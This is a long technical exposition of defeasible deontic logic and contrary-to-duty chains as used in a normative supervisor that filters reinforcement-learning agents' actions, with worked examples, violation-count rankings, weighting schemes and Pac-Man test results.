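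The algorithm works by simplifying the theory. When the robot signals without waiting, for example, "crossing" is a fact, so the algorithm deletes it from the conditions of r₁. There is no emergency, so the algorithm deletes r₂. Because the robot has signalled, the algorithm also cuts everything after "signal" from the chain, which leaves wait ⊗ signal. No conditions remain and no rule opposes waiting, so the algorithm records the duty to wait and removes "wait" from the chain. "Signal" is now first, and the algorithm records the duty to signal in the same way.

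In an emergency, the algorithm would instead find that there is no duty to wait. It would then delete "wait" and everything after it.

The algorithm uses lookup tables to go directly from a literal to the rules containing it. Comparing every literal with every rule would take time proportional to the square of the theory's size. Each change removes something from the theory, so the number of deletions cannot exceed the number of symbols at the start.

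Doubling the size of a norm base should roughly double the time for each derivation. But the size can grow quickly because the logic has no variables, so a norm about every ghost in a maze needs a separate copy for each ghost. The definition of size also leaves out the superiority relation, which can contain many more entries than there are rules.

### The pragmatic oddity

A person who breaks a promise may have a duty to keep it and a duty to apologise for breaking it. Many deontic logics let one combine duties through the axiom

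O(a) ∧ O(b) → O(a ∧ b)

which here yields a single duty to keep the promise and apologise for breaking it. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot called this the *pragmatic oddity*. In their example there should be no dog, but if there is a dog, there should be a warning sign. When there is a dog, standard deontic logic concludes that there ought to be a sign and no dog.

Prakken and Sergot's solution was to treat the duty to put up a sign as a different kind of obligation, one that presupposes the dog. Another solution is to drop the axiom, but this also blocks harmless combinations, such as a driver's duty to both stop and switch on the headlights. Governatori and colleagues accept that two separate duties can be in force at once, but they object to the combined duty because nobody could comply with it. They therefore allow two duties to combine only if neither depends on a violation of the other.

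The first version of their solution, from 2020, tested this by checking the order of lines in the proof. It allowed O(a ∧ b) only if ¬a did not appear before the duty to do *b*, and ¬b did not appear before the duty to do *a*. But the same theory can have several valid proofs with their lines in different orders. Suppose someone has broken a promise to a friend and also owes that friend an apology for an earlier insult. The duty to apologise would exist even without the broken promise, so it can safely combine with the duty to keep the promise. Yet the test allowed the combination only if the duty to apologise was derived from the insult before the broken promise appeared in the proof.

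The 2022 version removes this dependence on order. To test whether the duty to do *b* depends on a violation of the duty to do *a*, it deletes ¬a from the facts, along with every rule that could establish ¬a, and reruns the derivation. If the duty to do *b* is still derivable, it is independent of the violation. In the example, the duty to apologise is still derivable because of the insult. Without the insult, it would not be, and the logic would not combine the duties.

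The test also detects indirect dependence, for example when a violation matters only because it defeats a rule that would have blocked the other duty. The test relies on the stricter 2022 condition for violations. Under the 2012 condition, deleting ¬*a* from the facts would not remove the violation, because the absence of *a* would still count as one.

With more than two duties, the logic can derive some of them together without deriving all of them together. Suppose someone has neither returned a book nor repaid a loan, and either failure creates a duty to write an apology. The logic derives a duty to return the book and write the apology, since the unpaid loan is enough to require it. It likewise derives a duty to repay the loan and write the apology. But it does not derive a duty to do all three, because someone who returned the book and repaid the loan would have nothing to apologise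 for.

Combining duties takes extra computation because each duty in a combination needs its own derivation from a reduced theory. Rules with combined duties among their conditions may require further reductions. Governatori and colleagues show that checking any one combination takes time polynomial in the size of the theory. Listing every combined duty is not feasible for a large theory, because *n* literals can form about 2ⁿ combinations. The logic in Neufeld's 2024 paper avoids this problem because it cannot combine duties.

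## Translating a chain into rules a supervisor can run

The supervisor derives duties with SPINdle, an open-source Java program that computes the conclusions of a defeasible theory. Lam and Governatori, in *The making of SPINdle*, report that it can handle theories with over a million rules. According to Neufeld's dissertation, the supervisor's theories for "vegan" Pac-Man rarely had more than 50 rules, and SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to draw its conclusions.

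A rule in Neufeld's 2024 paper has exactly one literal as its conclusion, so a supervisor cannot use wait ⊗ signal ⊗ slow as it stands. SPINdle may have the same limit. Its feature list on SourceForge includes strict and defeasible rules, defeaters, priorities and modal operators, but not chains, and the manual for a later version written in Racket allows only a single literal as a conclusion. Neither document proves that the Java version would reject ⊗, but the supervisor papers don't depend on whether it does. The dissertation mentions Governatori's compensation operator when it discusses temporal logic, but it states fallback norms as pairs of conditional obligations. One norm requires *p* when *q* holds, and the other requires *r* when *q* holds and *p* does not.

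### Unfolding the crossing norm

To run the crossing norm, a drafter has to unfold the chain into one rule for each duty. The simplest way is to copy the three original clauses:

crossing ⇒_O wait

crossing, ¬wait ⇒_O signal

crossing, ¬wait, ¬signal ⇒_O slow

Written this way, the fallbacks still apply when an emergency has cancelled the duty to wait. A faithful unfolding prevents this by adding the earlier duties to the conditions:

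crossing ⇒_O wait

crossing, O(wait), ¬wait ⇒_O signal

crossing, O(wait), ¬wait, O(signal), ¬signal ⇒_O slow

The supervisor's language permits this, because a rule's conditions may include obligations. The two versions give different results in an emergency:

| The robot's action in an emergency | Duties it breaks under the simple rules | Duties it breaks under the faithful rules |
|---|---|---|
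| Wait | none | none |
| Signal | none | none |
| Slow | signal | none |
| Rush | signal, slow | none |

A supervisor using the simple rules would prevent the robot from rushing or even going slowly in an emergency. The chain leaves all four actions available to the robot.

The fallback norms in Neufeld's work follow the simple pattern. The merchant's rule is

at_danger, attacked ⇒_O negotiate

and it doesn't mention the prohibition on entering dangerous areas. If a drafter later permitted some merchants to enter, they would still have to negotiate when attacked. That may be sensible, but it is no longer a response to a violation. Nothing cancels the prohibition in the merchant game, so the faithful version would behave in the same way there.

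Faithful unfolding makes the norm base longer. The crossing chain contains four literals, counting its condition, while its three faithful rules contain twelve. In general, a chain of *n* duties with one condition becomes *n* rules with *n*(*n* + 1) literals in total, so ten duties would take 110 literals. If the superiority relation ranks the chain above another rule, the drafter must also copy that entry for each new rule.

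The last rule can be shortened to crossing, O(signal), ¬signal ⇒_O slow only if no other norm requires signalling. If another norm required robots to signal in fog, a robot that waited at a foggy crossing without signalling would have a duty to go slowly under the shortened rule, even though it had fulfilled its duty to wait.

### The two translators

At each step, two translators assemble the theory that SPINdle receives. The front-end translator converts the agent's state into facts. In the merchant game, states carry labels such as "attacked" and "has_ore", and the translator adds as facts the labels that apply and the negations of those that don't. In Pac-Man, it converts positions into facts such as pacman₂,₃ and ghost₂,₄. It leaves out walls and food pellets because no norm mentions them.

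The back-end translator converts the norm base into rules. An obligation to do *p* when *q* holds becomes q ⇒_O p, and a prohibition becomes q ⇒_O ¬p. These rules are defeasible even if the norm has no exceptions, so that a drafter can add exceptions later. A permission becomes a defeater. A defeater proves nothing, so other norms cannot use the permission as a premise. The dissertation therefore uses two rules for each permission. One derives that *p* is permitted, and the other uses this conclusion to block the prohibition.

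Constitutive rules about positions could make the theory very large, because each pair of cells needs its own rule. The translator writes only those that apply in the current state. If Pac-Man is at (2, 3) and a ghost is at (2, 4), for example, it adds

pacman₂,₃, ghost₂,₄ →_C inNorthRange

which records that the ghost is within range to the north. Neufeld and colleagues found this faster than giving SPINdle every possible rule at once.

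### Prohibitions that trigger prohibitions

Constitutive rules about actions caused more trouble, because the original supervisor removed an action only if the logic derived a prohibition on that specific action. In one of Neufeld's examples, a norm forbids breaking traffic laws, and jaywalking counts as breaking them. The natural translation of the second norm is

jaywalk →_C break_law

The logic cannot derive a prohibition on jaywalking from this rule and the prohibition on breaking the law, so the original supervisor would have let the agent jaywalk.

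Neufeld and colleagues solved this by writing the constitutive norm as a prohibition triggered by another prohibition:

O(¬break_law) ⇒_O ¬jaywalk

In vegan Pac-Man, a rule of this form forbids going north when a scared ghost is within range in that direction. Neufeld's dissertation calls such rules "strategy" rules and adds two more for each constitutive norm about an action. Under one of these, a duty to do the concrete action implies a duty to do the abstract one. For example, if Pac-Man had to go north, and going north counted as eating a ghost, he would have to eat a ghost.

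The other added rule has the form O(North) →_C eat. It lets the supervisor derive from a duty to go north that Pac-Man has eaten the ghost. The original supervisor needs this rule because, when no action complies, it tests each action by treating it as obligatory, not as already performed. Without the rule, a fallback duty that applies after eating a ghost would not come into force. The dissertation acknowledges that the choice of such rules is partly pragmatic, since they have to suit the supervisor's algorithms as well as the norm.

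### Only one action at a time

A reinforcement-learning agent can take only one action at each step, and the theory needs rules to express this. In the original design, they have the form

O(a) ⇒_O ¬a′

so a duty to do one action forbids every other action. The four actions at the crossing would need twelve such rules. The 2021 supervisor paper could do without them in vegan Pac-Man, whose only norm is a prohibition.

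These rules cause problems for fallback duties, because a duty to wait forbids both signalling and rushing. Neufeld's 2024 paper describes the general case. Suppose action *a* is obligatory and *b* is its fallback, but only *b* and *c* are available. The logic forbids both *b* and *c*, so the compliance test rejects them, even though the fallback norm requires *b*.

Another problem arises when two actions can fulfil the same duty. Suppose that singing, like unloading goods, counts as negotiating. A merchant under attack then has to unload or sing, but a rule with a single literal as its conclusion cannot express "unload or sing". Turning each constitutive norm into an obligation gives

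O(negotiate), attacked ⇒_O unload

O(negotiate) ⇒_O sing

The one-action rules make a duty to do one action forbid all the others, so the duties to unload and to sing can each hold only if the other fails. Neither has priority, so the logic derives neither. The merchant may then fight as well, because only a duty to do something else could have forbidden fighting. The encoding would have worked if unloading had been the only way to negotiate.

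Removing the one-action rules doesn't help. The logic would derive duties to unload and to sing, which the merchant cannot both fulfil in one step, and it would still have no way to forbid fighting.

### Checking what an action would fulfil

The dissertation first presents the solution as an alternative design that needs more computation, and the 2024 paper adopts it. For each available action, the redesigned supervisor adds the action to the facts as if the agent had taken it, runs SPINdle, and looks for duties that the logic derives without also deriving their fulfilment. The action complies if the supervisor finds none.

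The supervisor no longer has to derive a prohibition on each offending action, so the translations become simpler:

| Norm | Original encoding | Redesigned encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Jaywalking counts as breaking the law | O(¬break_law) ⇒_O ¬jaywalk | jaywalk →_C break_law |
| An agent that unloads cannot also sing | O(unload) ⇒_O ¬sing | unload →_C ¬sing |

For the merchant, the two ways of negotiating become

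unload, attacked →_C negotiate

sing →_C negotiate

If the merchant unloads or sings, the logic derives that it has negotiated and therefore fulfilled its duty. If it fights, no rule derives "negotiate", so the duty remains unfulfilled. The constitutive rules now only determine whether the merchant has fulfilled a duty, as Robaldo and Liga would have them do, and do not create new duties.

The redesign takes more computation because it runs SPINdle once for each available action, whereas the original supervisor runs it once per state as long as some action complies.

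Some permissions also become harder to express. Suppose a norm forbids proceeding at a red light, but a driver may turn right when it is safe, and turning right counts as proceeding. In the original design, an ordinary permission to turn right was enough. In the redesign, a permitted right turn still counts as proceeding, so it is still a violation. The dissertation solves this by asserting the action with a defeasible rule, ⇒_C right, and turning the permission into a defeater that blocks that rule. When the turn is permitted, the logic can no longer derive that the car turned right, or therefore that it proceeded.

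### When fulfilment is unproved but violation is too

The redesigned supervisor counts a violation when the logic does not prove that an obligation was fulfilled. Under the condition Governatori and colleagues gave in 2022, a ⊗ chain moves to its next obligation only when the logic proves a violation. Neufeld and colleagues described a violation in 2022 as O(p) ∧ ¬p, which is closer to the chain's test. The supervisor's 2024 definition covers every violation of that kind and also cases where the logic can prove neither *p* nor ¬p.

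For ordinary actions the two tests agree. If the robot signals, the rule signal →_C ¬wait proves that it has not waited, so the supervisor counts a violation and the unfolded chain moves on to the duty to signal. The tests also agree about state labels in the merchant game, because the front-end translator adds the negation of every label that does not apply. But if a sensor fails and a label is missing, the translator adds its negation too, so missing information can again become proof of a violation, which the 2022 condition was meant to avoid.

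The tests diverge for institutional facts, which hold only because some rule makes one thing count as another. Negotiating is an example, since it is neither a state label nor one of the merchant's actions. Suppose a drafter adds a fallback to the duty to negotiate, so that a merchant who does not negotiate must try to escape instead of fighting:

at_danger, attacked ⇒_O negotiate ⊗ escape

This extension is an invented illustration. Its faithful unfolding contains the rule

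at_danger, attacked, O(negotiate), ¬negotiate ⇒_O escape

If the merchant fights, the supervisor counts a violation of the duty to negotiate. But no rule concludes ¬negotiate, so the duty to escape never comes into force. Neufeld notes in the 2024 paper that failing to prove something cannot trigger a rule in this logic.

The 2012 condition gives a different result again. It looks only at the facts at the start of the derivation, and these do not include "negotiate" even when the merchant unloads, because the logic derives it later. Applied to this example, the three tests give:

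| Test | The merchant unloads | The merchant fights |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 condition for moving along a chain | moves on to "escape" | moves on to "escape" |
| 2022 condition for moving along a chain | does not move on | does not move on |
| 2024 definition of a violation | no violation | violation |

Only the 2024 definition distinguishes the two merchants correctly, but it is not a condition for moving along a chain, so the supervisor does not distinguish fighting from trying to escape. Either action breaks two duties, to stay out of danger and to negotiate, so the agent's learned policy would choose between them.

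A default rule closes the gap:

⇒_C ¬negotiate

The default rule is that the merchant has not negotiated unless something shows otherwise. If the merchant unloads, the strict rule for unloading overrides the default. If it fights, the default proves ¬negotiate and the duty to escape comes into force. Fighting then breaks three duties, while trying to escape still breaks two.

The supervisor counts a prohibition as violated unless the logic can prove that the agent did not take the forbidden action, so Neufeld's dissertation uses default rules to make that proof possible. One version of the merchant's norm base forbids the abstract action "enter_danger" and includes the rule ⇒_C ¬enter_danger. Without this rule, the logic could not prove that a merchant stepping into a safe cell had stayed out of danger, and the supervisor would count every move as a violation. The red-light example needs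 a similar rule, ⇒_C ¬proceed, because blocking the conclusion that the car proceeded does not prove that it did not proceed.

Default rules can also conflict with constitutive rules that have exceptions. Suppose unloading normally counts as negotiating, but not always, because bandits may refuse worthless goods. The drafter would then need to write a defeasible rule and rank it above the default. Otherwise the two rules block each other, and the supervisor counts a violation even when the merchant hands over valuable goods.

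## Filtering actions and choosing the least bad one

Once SPINdle has derived the duties in force, the supervisor turns them into a list of actions for the agent. In the 2021 and 2022 papers, an algorithm called ParseCompliant removes the actions that the norms forbid, and a second algorithm, LesserEvil, runs if no actions are left. In 2024, Neufeld replaced both with a single formula that returns the actions that leave the fewest obligations unfulfilled.

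### ParseCompliant

ParseCompliant takes SPINdle's conclusions and the list of actions open to the agent, and keeps only the conclusions about those actions. If these include a duty to perform one of the actions, the algorithm returns that action alone. Otherwise it removes every action they prohibit and returns the rest. Neufeld later pointed out that checking for prohibitions would be enough, because the one-action rules already turn a duty to do one action into a prohibition on all the others.

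The result is a list of compliant actions, which is empty in a normative deadlock or if SPINdle fails to produce a full set of conclusions. Neufeld and colleagues expect that failure when a rulebook contradicts itself.

### LesserEvil

When the list is empty, LesserEvil tests the available actions one at a time:

1. It adds a duty to perform the action to the facts.
2. It runs SPINdle on the enlarged theory.
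3. It reads SPINdle's log, which sorts the rules into applied, defeated and discarded. A discarded rule is one whose conditions do not hold.
4. It gives the action a score, the number of rules applied minus the number defeated.

The algorithm returns the action with the highest score. If several actions tie, it returns them all and the agent's policy chooses among them. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from the Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy. Kumārila, a seventh-century Mīmāṃsā author, wrote about conflicting commands in the Vedas and preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

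Suppose vegan Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side. The relevant rules are the ban on eating ghosts and three rules that extend it to going east, going west and stopping. If LesserEvil assumes a duty to go east, that duty defeats the rule against going east. The other three rules apply, so the score is 3 − 1 = 2. Going west and stopping also score 2, and the policy chooses among all three. A fallback duty can break such a tie. When Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that Pac-Man must stand still if he eats a ghost, the supervisor returned only Stop.

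The calculation also shows a weakness in the score. The ban on eating counts as applied in all three cases, although Pac-Man is about to break it. The 2021 paper equates rules applied with norms complied with, but a rule applies whenever its conditions hold and nothing defeats it, whatever the agent then does. In the corridor, the ban adds one point to every action and so doesn't affect the choice, but elsewhere such points can decide the outcome. For example, an action that leaves five rules applied and three defeated scores 2, while one that leaves two applied and one defeated scores 1, so LesserEvil prefers the action that defeats more rules.

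Neufeld's 2024 paper instead describes LesserEvil as counting the applicable rules that conflict with each action and returning the actions with the fewest conflicts. That version would choose the second action, and it is closer to Kumārila's principle than the score defined in the earlier papers.

LesserEvil runs the theorem prover again for each action it tests, so it is slower than ParseCompliant. It took 45.6 milliseconds on average in the vegan Pac-Man tests. The supervisor rarely needed it, and an agent with five possible actions needs at most five extra runs.

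### Counting unfulfilled obligations

The redesigned supervisor of 2024 adds each action itself to the facts, not a duty to perform it. It then collects the violations, the cases where the logic derives an obligation but not its fulfilment:

viol(s, a) = {¬p : the theory for state *s* and action *a* yields +∂_O p and −∂ p}

The size of this set is the violation count, and the supervisor returns the actions with the lowest count:

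A_N(s) = argmin |viol(s, a)|, taken over all actions *a* available in *s*

One formula now replaces both algorithms. If some action breaks no norm, the lowest count is 0 and the formula returns exactly the compliant actions. In a deadlock, it returns the least bad actions. For the merchant under attack, unloading leaves one obligation unfulfilled (to stay out of danger), while fighting leaves two, so the supervisor returns unloading.

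Counting literals instead of rules means that an action no longer gains points for rules that happen to apply, so only violations affect its ranking. Duplicate rules also add no weight. If one rule forbids U-turns in town and another forbids them near schools, a driver who makes a U-turn beside a town school breaks two rules but leaves only one literal, ¬U-turn, unfulfilled. A drafter can therefore restate a prohibition for clarity without giving it more weight, but a duty that rests on five independent norms also counts no more than a duty that rests on one.

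The count still depends on the drafter's vocabulary. Violating a single duty to "drive safely" counts once, but splitting it into duties to brake, signal and use headlights can raise the count to three. If a norm base forbids both breaking the law and jaywalking, and also contains the rule that jaywalking counts as breaking the law, jaywalking is counted as two violations. To avoid this double counting, a drafter who moves to the new supervisor should delete the old rules that derived one prohibition from another.

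The count depends only on the action and the state's labels, so Neufeld also proposes computing it in advance and storing it in a table, called a normative filter, that covers every combination of the labels the norms mention. With *n* such labels and *m* actions, building the table takes 2ⁿ × *m* runs of the theorem prover. The merchant's table took 484 milliseconds, but each additional label doubles the number of runs.

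### The count for a single chain

Applied to the faithful unfolding of wait ⊗ signal ⊗ slow, the formula gives these counts:

| The robot's action | Duties in force | Duties unfulfilled | Violation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | wait | none | 0 |
| Signal | wait, signal | wait | 1 |
| Slow | wait, signal, slow | wait, signal | 2 |
| Rush | wait, signal, slow | wait, signal, slow | 3 |

The supervisor lets the robot wait if it can. If it can't, the supervisor returns signalling if that is possible, otherwise going slowly, and rushing only if nothing else is possible. This is the order of the chain, although no rule in the norm base states an order.

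The same holds for any chain from which the agent fulfils at most one element. An agent that fulfils the third element has violated the first two, and it cannot violate the later ones because they never come into force. The violation count is therefore one less than the position of the fulfilled element, or the full length of the chain if the agent fulfils none. Governatori and Rotolo wanted a degree of violation that would rank signalling above going slowly, and for a single chain this count provides one.

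The formula is stricter than the chain in one respect. The supervisor removes every action except those with the lowest count, so a robot that can wait can never signal instead, even if signalling would fully make up for not waiting. Similarly, a customer under such a supervisor could never choose to pay late with interest while still able to pay on time.

### Adding a norm without a fallback

With more than one norm, the count and the chain can rank actions differently. The supervisor papers do not discuss this problem. The following analysis of the 2024 formula is original and uses an invented case.

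Suppose the town also forbids robots to block the cycle lane and provides no fallback for that ban. Roadworks have left the cycle lane as the only place to wait, so every action now violates something:

| The robot's action | Duties unfulfilled | Violation count | Norms broken without repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the lane | keep the lane clear | 1 | 1 |
| Signal | wait | 1 | 0 |
| Slow | wait, signal | 2 | 0 |
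| Rush | wait, signal, slow | 3 | 1 |

Waiting and signalling tie, and the robot's policy chooses between them by expected reward. But the two actions differ under the logic of ⊗. A robot that signals is in a sub-ideal situation because it has repaired its violation, while one that blocks the lane is in a non-ideal situation because nothing can repair the norm it has broken.

If the robot's horn is broken and it cannot signal, going slowly leaves two duties unfulfilled and blocking the lane leaves one, so the supervisor makes the robot block the lane. The chain, however, ranks going slowly above blocking the lane. Going slowly keeps the lane clear and fulfills an element of the chain, which repairs both violations, while the violation from blocking the lane is left unrepaired.

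This is a mistake if signalling and going slowly make up for the failure to wait, as ⊗ is supposed to mean, because the supervisor then penalises the robot for violations it has already compensated for. If these fallbacks only limit the harm from not waiting, the robot has committed two real wrongs by going slowly, and the supervisor is right to count both.

Counting violations also gives more weight to norms with more fallbacks. Rushing counts as three violations because the town wrote two fallbacks for the duty to wait. If it added a third, rushing would count as four. Hitting a pedestrian counts as only one if the ban on it has no fallback. If a robot had to either rush across an empty road or hit someone while keeping every other rule, this supervisor would require it to hit the person. A drafter who adds fallbacks to a minor traffic rule presumably doesn't intend to make it more important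 than a life.

### Other ways to rank

The supervisor could rank the four actions at the roadworks in other ways:

| Ranking | Order, best first | What the drafter must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Violation count | wait in the lane and signal (tied), slow, rush | the rules alone |
| Position in each chain | signal, slow, rush; no verdict on waiting in the lane | the order of each chain |
| Repaired cases first | signal, slow, wait in the lane, rush | which fallbacks repair a violation |
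| Weights or priority levels | depends on the values chosen | a weight or level for each duty |

Counting unfulfilled duties is simple. It needs no judgement about how serious each norm is, and anyone can check the result by listing those duties. It also suits fallbacks that only limit harm.

Ranking by position compares two actions norm by norm. One action is better than another if it does at least as well in every chain and better in at least one. Such a verdict is hard to dispute because it uses only preferences the drafter has already stated. But the comparison often gives no verdict. For example, waiting in the lane does better than signalling under the crossing norm but worse under the lane norm, so neither action is better overall. Adding up the positions would give a verdict, but for chains like these the sum amounts to the violation count. Judging an action by its worst position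 is no better, because third place in a chain of ten would then rank below complete failure of a norm with only one element.

A supervisor that puts repaired cases first would minimise the number of norms that the agent has broken without repair, and use the violation count to break ties. It would have to know which rules belong to the same chain and check whether the agent has fulfilled the last duty in force in each chain. The resulting order preserves the distinction between sub-ideal and non-ideal situations. It is also consistent with the legal view that a customer who has paid the interest has complied with the contract.

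Forrester's example shows the weakness of putting repaired cases first. If a drafter writes ¬kill ⊗ kill gently, a gentle murder counts as repaired. An agent forced to choose between murdering someone gently and dropping litter, with no fallback for littering, would choose the murder. This ordering is therefore safe only if the drafter uses chains just for fallbacks that really compensate for the violation. Even then, a trivial unrepaired violation would count as worse than any number of serious repaired ones.

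### Conflicts that rule priorities cannot settle

The superiority relation is of limited use for handling serious norms because it only decides between rules with opposite conclusions. Neufeld acknowledges in the 2024 paper that it cannot settle an indirect dilemma, in which an agent cannot fulfil two duties together even though their conclusions do not contradict each other. She suggests weighted violations as a possible remedy and leaves them to future work.

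Plato's dilemma is a standard example. A woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child then has to go to hospital. The duties to meet and to help are different literals, so ranking one rule above the other has no effect. Whichever duty she fulfils, she violates the other, so both actions have a violation count of 1 and a supervisor would leave the choice to the policy.

The drafter could add a defeater that, in an emergency, cancels the duty to meet the friend. The supervisor would then return only the trip to hospital. But the promise would no longer bind her, so any fallback duty that depends on breaking it, such as apologising, would not arise. A weight lets the supervisor prefer the hospital while still recording that she broke her promise.

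### Weak constraints

Answer set programming (ASP), a neighbouring field, already had weights. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses ASP to express norms. An ASP solver searches for sets of conclusions, called answer sets, that satisfy all the rules of a program. A *weak constraint* is a condition that an answer set may break for a penalty, and it has a weight and a level. The solver minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level, then settles ties at each lower level in turn.

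For Plato's dilemma, Hatschka and colleagues put the woman's duty to help the child at level 3 and her duty to meet the friend at level 2. The solver returns a single answer set, in which she must help the child. Their program requires an agent to carry out every obligation in its answer set, so the duty to meet the friend is not among the conclusions, and the broken promise is recorded only as a cost. In defeasible deontic logic, the broken obligation would remain among the conclusions.

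Their method offers two ways to express importance. If one duty always outranks another, the drafter gives it a higher level, and no number of violations at a lower level can outweigh one at a higher level. To assign levels, the drafter draws an arrow from each duty to every less important one. Duties with no outgoing arrows get level 2, since the program uses level 1 to discourage needless obligations. The drafter removes those duties, gives level 3 to the ones that now have no outgoing arrows, and continues upwards.

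The drafter uses weights when smaller duties should add up. If three duties together matter as much as a fourth, the drafter puts all four at the same level, gives each of the three a weight of 1, and gives the fourth a weight of 3.

Hatschka and colleagues tested the levels in Pac-Man, where the highest-ranked norm forbids eating the blue ghost. Lower-ranked norms forbid eating the orange ghost and require Pac-Man to stop for one move after eating a ghost. When he is trapped between the two ghosts, the levels require him to eat the orange one, whereas LesserEvil under the vegan norms left that choice to the policy. Over 1,000 games, he ate an average of 0.043 orange ghosts and 0.002 blue ghosts per game.

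Hatschka and colleagues' treatment of contrary-to-duty obligations has the same weakness as the simple unfolding of a chain. Their general pattern penalizes the agent if it has not done A and has no duty to do B, without checking whether it had a duty to do A. In one of their puzzles, a cottage must have no fence, any fence must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. They had to add the seaside exception to the rule about white fences as well, because otherwise a permitted fence would still have to be white.

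### Giving the crossing duties weights

Weighting would need only a small change to the 2024 supervisor, which would add up the weights of the unfulfilled duties instead of counting the duties. The present formula is the special case in which every weight is 1. Nobody appears to have applied weighting to reparation chains, so the following calculation is also original.

Any positive weights preserve the order within a single chain, because each step down adds a violated duty without removing any, which raises the total weight. The drafter can therefore set the weights solely to compare one norm with another.

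At the roadworks, suppose "wait" and "signal" each have a weight of 1, while "slow" and the ban on blocking the lane each have a weight of 3. Signalling then has a penalty of 1, going slowly 2, waiting in the lane 3 and rushing 5. This order puts repaired cases first because the last duty in the chain weighs more than all the earlier ones together, so an agent that repairs its violation always gets a lower penalty than one that doesn't. A ban on hitting pedestrians could have a weight of 100, or a level of its own, and no list of fallbacks for a traffic rule would outweigh it.

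Exceptions can undermine this arrangement. Near the hospital, a defeater cancels the duty to signal, so a robot that rushes past receives a penalty of only 1, for failing to wait, even though it has made no reparation.

Choosing the weights is the larger difficulty. Someone has to decide, for example, that blocking a cycle lane is three times as bad as failing to wait, and a drafter who adds a norm may have to revisit the weights of others. Levels only have to be put in order, but they rule out trade-offs between levels. Hatschka and colleagues add that their method makes all obligations comparable, while some sets of norms may contain options that have no common measure.

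### Later systems

Adam and Eiter's *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends weak constraints to sequences of actions. Their system needs a model of the environment to plan several steps ahead. It can put penalties for violations at a higher level than the policy's preferences, or trade them off against expected reward. They describe the 2022 supervisor as roughly the case where the plan is one step long.

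In one test, an agent crosses a 100-by-100 grid and should avoid trampling plants. It trampled 11.2 plants on average without supervision, 6.0 with planning one step ahead, and 3.5 with planning four steps ahead. Like the car on the one-way road, an agent that looks only one step ahead can run into violations it could have avoided.

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replace trial and error with an algorithm that selects the training weights from an order of priority.

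*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) rebuilds the supervisor in a deontic version of ASP and adds explanations of its choices. At run time, the supervisor still returns the actions with the fewest violations. If several remain and all of them violate something, it can use an ordered list of values that the norms promote to choose among them.

The paper's example is a taxi with a passenger on board when a hurricane arrives. The taxi ought to be somewhere safe and, failing that, to head for safety. It also ought to be at the passenger's destination and, failing that, to head there. The shelter is to the west and the passenger's hotel is to the east. Going west breaks three of the four duties, because the taxi has reached neither place and is driving away from the hotel. Going east also breaks three, but the list puts Safety above Duty, so the taxi goes west.

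The values only break ties, so they could settle the choice between signalling and waiting in the cycle lane if the drafter had linked each norm to a value. They would not help the robot with the broken horn. Going slowly has a count of 2 and blocking the lane has a count of 1, so the supervisor would discard going slowly before it used the values.

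## Testing fallback duties in Pac-Man

A fallback duty applies only when an agent has broken the duty before it or cannot avoid breaking it, so a test needs an environment in which violations happen. In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues used a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets, two "power pellets" that make ghosts scared, and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, that wander at random. Winning the game adds 500 points, and losing it deducts 500. Each power pellet gives Pac-Man a chance to eat both ghosts for 200 points apiece, so the highest possible score is 2,170 if he may eat ghosts and 1,370 if he may not. The ban can therefore lower his score by 800 points a game, which makes it a demanding norm for an agent that has learned to maximise its score.

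Pac-Man is still the usual benchmark in this field. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) uses a smaller maze of 5 by 18 cells, though it enforces the norms through penalties during training rather than a supervisor.

### Results with and without the supervisor

In the 2022 tests, each agent trained for 250 games and then played 1,000 more under each set of norms. Neufeld and colleagues compared two learned policies. The "safe" policy came from an algorithm that does not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it avoids them all. The "hungry" policy distinguishes them and hunts the scared ones. The vegan norm base gave these results:

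| Policy | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | off | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.067 |
| Safe | on | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.020 |
| Hungry | off | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Hungry | on | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |

With the supervisor on, the hungry agent ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games instead of about 1,740. It won about as often, and the small changes in games won are within the range of chance for batches of this size. Its average score fell by 398 points. About 340 of these were lost because it ate fewer ghosts, and longer routes and waiting probably account for most of the rest.

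The supervised hungry agent ate no ghosts in the 100-game tests that Neufeld and colleagues reported in 2021, but rare violations may not show up in so few games.

The supervisor was fast enough for a game of this kind. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to draw its conclusions, and 97 at most. Ranking the moves in a deadlock took 45.6 milliseconds on average and 114 at most. Five extra runs of the prover would add about 5.5 milliseconds at the average speed, so most of the delay must have another cause, perhaps building a new theory for each move and reading the prover's log.

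All these tests used the original supervisor, with ParseCompliant and LesserEvil, so they provide no evidence about the violation count that the redesigned supervisor uses instead of LesserEvil. Neufeld explains in the dissertation that the original supervisor's speed was an advantage when running batches of 1,000 games.

Pac-Man lost many more games under other norm bases. A "cautious" version also forbade him to enter the cells with power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become scared. He ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of his games, although he doesn't need the power pellets to win. One reason is that the policy doesn't account for the ban and still ranks the forbidden move highest. When the supervisor removes that move, the second-best option is sometimes to stand still, so Pac-Man can wait beside the pellet until a ghost catches him. An "over-cautious" version closed off whole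 regions that contained ordinary food, and he lost every game.

The size of the maze matters too. In the dissertation's tests in a miniature maze with one ghost, the vegan norm base cut the share of games won from 68.5% to 46.6%. Neufeld attributes this to the lack of safe places to go.

### Positions where every move breaks the ban

The supervisor saves a report whenever it finds no compliant move, and Neufeld and colleagues used these reports to find out why Pac-Man still ate ghosts. In nearly all cases, Pac-Man was in a corridor or at a corner, with a scared ghost close by in each of the two directions he could go. In the only exception, which occurred once in two thousand games, he was in a dead end with a scared ghost at the entrance.

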